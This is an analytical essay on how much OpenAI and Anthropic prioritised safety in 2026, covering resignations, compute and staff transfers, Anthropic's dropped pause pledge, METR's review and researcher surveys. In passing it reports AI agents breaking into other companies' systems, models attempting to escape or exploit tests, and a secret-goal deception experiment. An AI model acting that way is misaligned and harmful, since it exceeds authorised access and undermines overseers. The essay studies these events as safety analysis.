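David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, and resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, he blamed a culture that starts from optimism about solving problems as they come up. Under what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases a system, looks for faults and improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

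He compared the labs with nuclear plants, which engineers build with enough layers of protection that one broken part or human mistake shouldn't cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes his view that AI labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor", although an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a meltdown. He wanted labs to learn from experts in fields like nuclear power. He also thought that before building much more capable models, labs needed new science to know how a model would behave when nobody was watching.

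The events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all the riskiest tool-using work only after its agents attacked another company, and paused much more work after the new safeguards failed in September. But it imposed the extra rules for Astra because of a test result, before that model was known to have harmed anyone, which is how a preventive system should work.

Robinson's complaint about engineers' time may be more relevant to safety's share of resources than his complaint about optimism. He wrote that he could have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were constantly absorbed in current projects, according to Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*. A company can employ many safety staff and still leave them little time for anything except the next launch, which a headcount would not show. Robinson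 worked on policy and safety reports, though, so his account is better evidence about those teams than about how executives allocated chips.

He had seen some change at OpenAI before he left. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes a September post in which he wrote that things there were "changing significantly by the day", but that he didn't know whether they were changing fast enough.

OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It said it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The pauses in August and September support the claim about slowing down. The reply doesn't really address Robinson's point about culture, because a company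 that pauses after every failure is still learning from failures.

Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who had challenged Anthropic's record, made a different charge, of self-interested hype. OpenAI had an incentive for it, because a company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model's capability to customers and investors, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace, which is also what a chief executive would want the public to believe.

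Outside investigators examined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI shelved a model it could have sold, so the whole episode is unlikely to have been hype. Hype is a more reasonable worry about the figures for compute and engineers, which OpenAI's executives volunteered and could have presented in the most flattering way.

### Greater conviction or a higher cost of neglect

As in the one-developer formula, the total resources OpenAI moved to safety can't show whether its leaders came to care more about a disaster or to expect a bigger loss from one. The timing of the move and the kind of work OpenAI favoured give some clues.

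The timing suggests that the expected loss rose. In an April New Yorker piece, Altman distanced himself from traditional AI safety work. By August he was saying that getting safety right was "more important than any company's momentum", as Mowshowitz quotes him. Values rarely change that much in four months, but he had a lot of new information. OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and the next one might be more dangerous.

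Pachocki's history supports the same conclusion. At least one leader at OpenAI had been seriously concerned for years, but the company made its large transfers only after the intrusion and the tests of Astra. Pachocki described spending a night at the office in mid-2023 trying to take in the prospect of machines smarter than people. OpenAI also hid the chain of thought in its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from pressure that would make it less useful for monitoring.

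Another decision suggests that the intrusion did not make OpenAI's leaders put safety first in general. At the end of July, after tracing the attack to its own agents, OpenAI reportedly disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* attributes this to the Financial Times. OpenAI gave senior staff on other teams responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. That may have brought the work closer to the people building the models, and the company may have planned the change before July. But leaders newly convinced that catastrophic risk was serious might at least have postponed it.

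If its agents break into other companies, OpenAI faces lawsuits, lost customers and a harder share sale. Isolated research systems, internet restrictions and monitoring reduce those losses. The public would bear most of the harm from permanent loss of control over a future system, and research that might prevent it may earn OpenAI nothing for years. Spending on that research would therefore be better evidence of safety buy-in than spending on those safeguards.

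The measures with figures mostly concern security and monitoring. Brockman's engineers went to security, and the 20% is for monitoring models. Chen's 5–10% went to "safety", which could include long-term alignment research, but the figure doesn't separate that research from monitoring.

In August, OpenAI announced more alignment work. It said it would use its existing techniques at more stages of RL, train models to be more honest about their actions, and discourage them from exploiting flaws in how developers score their work. Much of this falls under what Pachocki calls goal alignment, meaning that a model tries to do the task it was given. He says such work has been very useful in practice, but he considers value alignment more important in the long term. A value-aligned model would act on good principles in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it believed anyone was watching. OpenAI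 has not published how much compute it devotes to value alignment.

The evidence so far suggests that OpenAI changed its behavior more because neglecting safety now has worse consequences than because its leaders' values changed greatly. The September decisions weaken that conclusion a little, because the company paused far more work than the failed run and gave up a planned release. But it made those decisions after another failure, so they can't show what OpenAI would do when nothing had recently gone wrong.

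A better test would be whether OpenAI still gives safety the extra compute after a year without a serious incident. If it did, fear of the next embarrassment would be a weaker explanation. But Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the company's safety requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see" (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*). Under such a policy, OpenAI could reasonably spend less on safety if its models became easier to trust, so outsiders would need to see its risk assessments as well as its budget. They would also need to know whether Chen meant a lasting percentage of compute or a fixed number of chips, which would become a smaller share as OpenAI's capacity grew.

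## Anthropic: founding aim, policy changes and the 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model and began moving more than 100 people to safety work. It said that no incident had prompted the decision, whereas OpenAI moved resources to safety after its agents had attacked another company. Anthropic's founders also aimed more clearly than any other lab's founders to put safety first. The company's record, which includes promises it dropped, is therefore probably the best available test of whether strong safety buy-in survives competition.

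### The founding argument and the Race to the Top

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, they said they left to build a company that put safety first from the beginning. They also believed that leading on safety required building advanced models as well as writing papers. For example, Vox reported in 2023 that Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wanted to give a version of the company's model Claude a secret goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether standard training removed the deception. The experiment required a model capable of pursuing a secret goal, which few people outside the labs could train.

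Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a fuller version of the argument. He thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so their methods matter a great deal, and a careful company that also succeeds commercially could change how the others behave. Amodei concluded that the total risk would be lower with Anthropic than without it.

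Amodei calls Anthropic's intended way of influencing other labs the Race to the Top. If Anthropic adopts a safety practice and becomes known for it, some engineers with offers from several labs will choose Anthropic partly for that reason. Amodei says he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If they adopt it, Anthropic loses its recruiting advantage, but the industry's normal standard rises. He says customers and the media sometimes create the same kind of pressure.

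The one-developer formula shows why this could work on a rival that doesn't care much about safety. Suppose safety work also attracts talent worth R per unit of safety share. The developer then gives up only B − R per unit, and its best share becomes ln(wkD/(B−R))/k. With the earlier starting values and R equal to half of B, the share rises from 11% to 18%, the same increase that doubling the developer's buy-in would produce.

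A rival might publish risk reports or admit outside testers to attract a few excellent engineers. It has much less reason to copy a delay, because it can win Anthropic's customers by not delaying. The Race to the Top should therefore do more to encourage safety research and transparency than to slow development.

Amodei's account of the recruits is hard to check, since he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits.

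Public policies are better evidence that labs copy each other. After Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, other leading companies wrote their own. In September 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz, both labs have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect the labs' intellectual property.

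Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has an inherent drawback. A company has more power to raise other companies' safety standards if it is in the lead, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says a company that is not in the lead can still have some of this influence, but he does not estimate how much extra safety Anthropic gets in return for the extra speed.

### The undefined safety level, May 2025

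Anthropic's 2023 framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was meant to keep the company from releasing any model that was too dangerous for the safeguards it had in place. Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The policy sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at the time were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level up.

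Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition would include the abilities that put a model at that level and "warning sign evaluations", tests of whether a model was close to it. The promise would have made the company write each rule before it had a finished model whose release depended on it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had still not defined ASL-4 as it had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic had revised it in October 2024 so that the levels meant increasingly strict sets of safeguards, which it did not have to define in advance. After the article appeared, the company added that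 its current policy did set out the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but noted that the detailed warning-sign tests were still missing.

The two sides also disagreed about how openly Anthropic had changed the promise. Its main page of past versions didn't flag the change, though a marked-up document linked from that page discussed it. The spokesperson objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could rewrite the policy at will. The chief executive and another officer have to propose any change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of the directors. But these are all parts of Anthropic, so nobody outside the company could have enforced the original wording.

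This episode is fairly weak evidence that competition was weakening Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic did not mention rivals in its defence, and it applied the stricter safeguards before it was sure the model needed them. The company may have found that it couldn't write good tests for a level of ability it had never seen. But a lab under competitive pressure would also find it convenient to put off writing a rule that might later stop a release.

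### The dropped pledge to pause, February 2026

The next policy change is much more clearly connected to competition. Under the old policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic replaced this rule with more flexible responses in February 2026. Anthropic now publishes plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models, but if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

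An Anthropic executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested around then that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

A serious argument supports the change. If Anthropic stopped while equally capable rivals continued, the world would face much the same danger, with one fewer careful developer at the frontier. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a leader determined to win can be only as cautious as its lead allows. Anthropic's new policy rests on roughly the same reasoning.

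But a promise to stop matters most when a lab has the most to lose by stopping, which for a frontier lab is usually when rivals are close behind. Unlike the old pledge, the new policy largely doesn't apply in that situation. The change also fits poorly with the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic is supposed to adopt demanding practices first so that other labs follow. Rivals had copied the general form of its framework, but their commitments weren't strict enough for Anthropic to keep its own pledge.

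None of this proves that Anthropic's leaders cared less about disasters than before, since they may have cared just as much and concluded that pausing alone would prevent very few of them. Either way, their concern was not enough to make them keep the pledge once rivals were moving fast.

### Safety and speed in the share prospectus

Anthropic acknowledged in its draft prospectus for investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research, and it described the returns on that spending as unclear.

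Anthropic was much more definite about the returns on new models, writing that releases drive customers' usage and revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive. An investor reading this would expect a delay to reduce revenue but could not tell how much revenue safety work brings in.

The company's estimate of 6% for a week in July fills some of the gap. The Indian Express also reports that safety took 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. Other coverage described the 12% as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute, so it isn't a reliable second measure of safety's share.

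According to Mowshowitz's reading of the version of the prospectus that Anthropic made public in October, the company's business plan centers on "closing the loop", which means using AI models to develop better ones. He says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Any rule that keeps a new model out of research therefore restricts what Anthropic considers its most important activity, though he cites no dollar value for it.

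When Anthropic wrote this, it had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs had fallen from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. But the company had signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Some of these are conditional, but Anthropic will need to grow very fast to pay for the rest. With these commitments, it can easily afford a six-week delay but would have much more trouble with a two-year one.

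### METR's review of Anthropic's pace

METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic invited the review, supplied internal data and let METR interview its staff. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express summarises them.

Anthropic combines a set of benchmark scores into one index, its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. The main result is that its models' scores on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers who still controlled the work, and saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress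 from accelerating further.

Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration.

Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with the model Mythos 5. These estimates, from interviews and informal polls, are far above the doubling in the benchmark scores. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, or they may be right about their own tasks while the company's progress depends on other things, such as how long experiments take to run.

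The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, which may have improved faster than abilities that are harder to test. Anthropic also removed a good deal from the published report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of the conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders have to rely on METR's account of some of the most important evidence.

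In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons, the acceleration and the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the misbehaviour that researchers needed to study, but that by 2026 researchers had plenty to study and too little time. METR's review supports his description of the problem, but it also shows that Anthropic was adding to it.

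It could also have had consequences under Anthropic's own policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz recounts that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, based on her reading of the report and the policy. McCandlish promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood.

### The transfers and the delay

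Anthropic said at the end of August that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, months before the review (Fortune, 2026). It had also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape or exploit a test.

In July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, along with some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Like OpenAI's in August, these pauses followed an accident.

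The measures of 30 November went further. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of the staff transfers and the training delay. Scripps News reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

| When | What Anthropic did | Stated size or length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2026 | Moved product engineers to security | About 150 | Fortune |
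| After the July disclosures | Paused outside cyber evaluations and some training | Temporary | Axios |
| Before 30 November | Moved technical staff, mainly from the RL, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Dozens | Mathur |
| From 30 November | Began moving more employees to the same kinds of work, including some senior technical leaders | More than 100 | Mathur |
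| Announced 30 November | Put back pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January | At least six weeks | Mathur |
| Announced 30 November | Paused general release of new frontier models | No end date reported | Scripps News |
| Announced 30 November | Began a trial in which each new model that advances the frontier must wait before it helps with capability research | 14 days | Mathur |

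All these figures come from Anthropic, and there are no reports of anyone outside the company checking them. Outside evaluators had started work there by November, so an independent check may be possible later.

The dozens of people who moved before 30 November are the most informative part of the transfers, because moving people out of the RL, pre-training and inference teams takes labour directly from capability work. Those teams train the models and keep them running, whereas product engineers build things for customers. The reports don't specify where the next 100 or more came from, how Anthropic divided them between alignment and security, or how long they will stay.

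The numbers are also hard to turn into a share of staff, because the reports give no count of Anthropic's technical employees. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a weak source, put the total workforce at roughly 5,000 in June. On that basis, the 150 engineers would be 3% of all staff and the later 100 would be 2%. With the dozens in between, the total would be around 6%, if Anthropic counted nobody twice. If half the workforce were technical, that total would be around 12% of technical staff. Like OpenAI's figures, these describe a change, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many people worked on safety beforehand.

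Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, and Chinese developers are seldom more than a year behind them. If, as METR estimates, Anthropic now makes progress 1.9 times as fast as it used to, it gains about 47 extra weeks of progress a year, measured at the old pace. Stopping completely for six weeks would lose about 11 of those weeks, or about a quarter of the gain. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the company can keep improving the models it has already trained.

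How much the waiting period slows research is even less certain. Anthropic finished three models in about three months, so a newly trained model may have only five or six weeks before a better one replaces it. The wait takes up two of those weeks, but researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Part of the wait may also overlap with checks that Anthropic would have made anyway before letting its staff use a new model. Safety and security researchers can use the model as soon as it passes those checks, which gives them a short head start over capability researchers.

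### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety, and that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had led to the delay. The circumstances give this some support. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had told investors in October that it would not slow development alone, but a month later it did slow down slightly, even though Google had not.

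But the company also had practical reasons to wait. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it was setting up restricted clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. A company that cared only about profit might well finish that work before creating its most valuable asset. Anthropic had already mentioned in its prospectus that it had delayed training over security concerns. This may have been the same delay, in which case the decision predates METR's report and the share sale. A delay for security reasons wouldn't contradict Amodei's statement about incidents, because a company can worry about its defences before anyone breaches them.

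The delay could also have been an ordinary schedule slip. Amodei announced on November 30 that training planned for November would start in January. Large training runs can slip because chips, data or code aren't ready, and outsiders can't tell whether this one would have started on time without the announced delay. A schedule slip is a weaker explanation for the transfer of staff, which would tend to delay the project further.

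Marketing is another possible motive. Amodei has long argued that safety and commercial success go together, and he told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). A lab that delays a model for safety also hints that the model will be very powerful. But this would be an expensive way to advertise, since Anthropic had stopped giving customers new frontier models while Google was offering them several, and Amodei called the resulting delays costly.

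The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That added roughly $200 billion to the company's value, but the report did not explain the rise. The shares had been trading for only 11 days, in which the company's value had dropped from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, so large movements in either direction were not unusual. If the essay did cause the rise, investors may have liked the lower risk of an accident, the hint of a powerful model or the prospect of rules that would burden smaller rivals. Amodei could not have counted on the rise when he decided to delay.

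Some critics think the main purpose of the measures was to shape regulation. Amodei published them alongside a proposal for federal legislation and said they demonstrated Anthropic's belief in its principles. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that rules for labs with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai had already described an earlier Anthropic call for a pause as part of a longer campaign of policy advocacy, which included limits on military work and regular reports on threats.

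Amodei openly wants to influence the law, which is compatible with believing in the waiting period. In Gan's models, a common rule reduces risk far more than restraint by one lab, so a leader who believed something similar would use his company's restraint to argue for a rule. The waiting period also gives a rough idea of how much competition limits that restraint. Anthropic accepted 14 days for itself but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of everyone, so its own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it thinks the industry needs. Some of that gap may be bargaining, and Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. But the gap is what one would expect from a company that believes in waiting and can't wait long alone without falling too far behind its competitors.

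Staff pressure could also have contributed, since the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit in September with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic most likely acted out of real concern, practical need and a political aim. Its buy-in seems strong enough for it to accept a delay of weeks and move people out of its core training teams without an accident forcing it to. That buy-in did not keep it from dropping a promise to stop for as long as safety required, whatever rivals did.

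### Mowshowitz's criticism of the standard

Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, which would apply even if Amodei's motives were entirely sincere. He thinks the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards is still woefully inadequate. By competing at the frontier, the company draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to match its safety standard. If that standard is too low to prevent a disaster, he doesn't think getting others to meet it justifies drawing them into the race to superintelligence, especially since Amodei grants that a company can raise standards without being in the lead.

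Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about how hard the problem is. Amodei believes good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz calls this a theory of "operational excellence", in which a well-run company that takes moderate care can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He agrees this largely works for today's systems but doubts it will work for much more capable ones. If he is right, a lab that values safety very highly could spend what its leaders think is enough and still spend far too little, or spend it on the wrong things.

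Amodei writes that Anthropic would guard against that kind of error by stopping if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe development is possible nor how he would find out that it wasn't. The delay raises a smaller version of the same problem, because Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and the people who judge that progress also want to train the model.

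## Researchers' surveys, letters and resignations

Executives decide how a lab divides its chips and engineers, but they rely on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. Most AI researchers say safety research should have higher priority. Some lab employees have gone further and signed letters, criticised their employers in public or resigned.

### What published researchers want

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Seventy-two percent of respondents wanted more or much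 more AI safety research.

Earlier surveys found similar majorities. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68% of machine-learning researchers thought AI safety, broadly defined, should have a higher priority. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15%. It found that 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, and a third wanted it to be "much" higher, which AI Impacts wrote was more than twice the proportion in 2016. A clear majority of researchers therefore already held this view when OpenAI was refusing its Superalignment team's requests for chips, so their general approval evidently wasn't enough to shift compute to safety.

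One reason may be that the question includes no trade-off. AI Impacts describes it as a question about the priority of research aimed at minimising the risks of AI systems. A respondent could ask for much more of this research without saying how much more, or what a lab should give up for it. The answers therefore measure approval of safety research better than buy-in.

Respondents faced something closer to a trade-off in a question about the pace of AI development. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% of them wanted more safety research but did not choose a slower pace.

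Researchers may also have different dangers in mind when they ask for more safety research. In the same survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. A lab that spent more on detecting fake videos would satisfy some of the 72% without doing anything to control more powerful systems.

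The low response rate is another worry, since people who are anxious about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have been skewed towards alarm. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that critics underestimate how robust the surveys are, partly because AI Impacts had described its methods too briefly.

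If researchers who wanted more safety work were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true figure behind the 72% would be roughly 56%, still a majority. If they were three times as likely, it would be roughly 46%.

### How lab staff differ from published authors

AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents people at frontier labs, because the labs publish less and less at the conferences it draws on. Lab staff know more about unreleased models than most academics do and have much more money at stake. Their views could differ from the survey results in either direction.

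Surveys of lab staff are scarce. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and academia. The interviewees disagreed about whether AI that improves itself is possible, how soon it might arrive and what risks it would pose. Such interviews can bring out people's reasons, but 25 people are too few to estimate what proportion of a lab's staff would accept a slower release schedule.

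A newer poll suggests that concern has grown among researchers in general. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted frontier development slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped. The higher figure is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' survey, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the two surveys recruited different people and asked different questions, so the rise could be smaller than it looks.

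The staff who speak in public tend to be much more worried. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The median answer to AI Impacts' question, which also counted permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%.

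Palisade says its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews are good evidence that some people inside the labs are seriously alarmed, but not of how common that alarm is.

### Letters and public statements

Signing a letter is the easiest way for staff to act, and its effect depends on what the signers ask for. In 2023 many AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't include a budget or a deadline.

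In July 2026 staff at several labs signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and two of the labs endorsed it. These endorsements are hard to interpret because the signatories may have persuaded their employers or may have asked for something the employers already wanted, such as restraint that would also apply to their rivals.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces one post from the thread, which had more than 24 million views.

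His comparison of the two companies is his most useful evidence about buy-in. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, people understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If he is right, greater concern at Anthropic was not enough to overcome competition. This is one person's impression of two large companies, but few people have done the same kind of work at both.

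Several colleagues who were staying publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Drake Thomas, who also works on safety there, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

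Sceptics suspected other motives. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that President Trump said "negative forces" were raising dangers that would never materialise, and that some critics pointed out that both companies had financial reasons to delay their share sales. That suspicion fits executives better than Coxon, who had just given up his job. Coxon accused the companies of playing down how powerful their systems would become.

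### Disagreement inside the labs

Lab staff seem more divided than the reaction to Coxon might suggest. On the day he resigned, OpenAI researchers were celebrating the company's claim that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics. According to Hindustan Times, people inside OpenAI saw it as a victory in a commercial race. Many of the people whose support a larger safety budget would need probably chose the job because they enjoy this kind of work.

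OpenAI's staff also disagreed in public about David Robinson's criticism of its safety culture. Joshua Achiam called the core of it "substantial and correct", while an employee who posts as "roon" called the company's practice of releasing systems and learning from their faults "a massive success". Mowshowitz, who quotes both, sees a milder split at Anthropic. He finds its technical staff unusually thoughtful about the dangers, but says much of the company believes it will muddle through because it is better run than its rivals.

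In November 2026 Axios reported that many lab employees also doubted that their companies could safely release specific models that were still internal. Executives may find this dissent more useful than a general warning about extinction, because they can learn from it which release to hold back.

### Political donations

Staff who can't change a lab's budget themselves can support laws that would change it. Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York, supported the right of states to pass AI safety rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted him to lose his June 2026 primary. But Pho and Waldron (2026) report in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that the OpenAI employees who donated most gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him. At Anthropic, employees and executives were on the same side.

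These donations cost the donors money, so they are better evidence of conviction than survey answers. However, the analysis covers only top donors, a small and wealthy group, and people give to candidates for many reasons. Supporting state regulation also isn't the same as wanting one's own lab to spend more on safety, though a donor could reasonably see rules for everyone as the only way to bring that about.

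Brockman later abandoned plans to give an additional $25 million. Axios cited this as an example of researchers' growing influence, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). He may have had other reasons too. Even if the staff changed his mind, the decision was about political money, and an executive can give way on that without reallocating any compute.

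### Why labs have to listen

Labs compete fiercely for a small number of elite researchers. International Business Times reports that this competition pushed pay packages for the most sought-after people into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Some researchers also have favourable vesting terms for their shares and considerable freedom to talk publicly about their work and employers.

A lab that pays so much to keep one person should be willing to spend a lot to keep several. Moving 1% of OpenAI's 2025 R&D compute spending to safety would have cost around $80 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of that spending. If that kept even one or two of its most expensive researchers from leaving, it could be worthwhile to an executive who didn't care about safety at all.

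Besides threatening to resign, researchers can decline to work on a project, which matters most when only a few people know how to run it. They can also tell job candidates what a lab is like, and Anthropic's Race to the Top depends on candidates caring about that. Like the recruiting benefit in the one-developer formula, all these threats mean that a lab loses more by keeping its safety share low.

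The people with the most leverage are those a lab would find hardest to replace, and many of them probably do capability work. A lab that neglects safety may not much mind losing a safety researcher. OpenAI disbanded Jan Leike's team when he resigned in May 2024. But when a pre-training researcher like Coxon leaves, the lab loses skills it needs for its next model.

Staff do not always use their power to promote caution. The staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 helped Altman return and led to Sutskever, the Superalignment team's most influential supporter, losing his seat on the board.

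### What weakens the pressure

The most obvious restraint on employees is their shares in the company. Those who expect to become rich from a share sale have a reason to stay until then and to avoid saying anything that would lower the price. In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A sale could later make it easier for staff to leave, because those who can sell their shares can afford to go. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so its employees may become more independent once any limits on selling expire.

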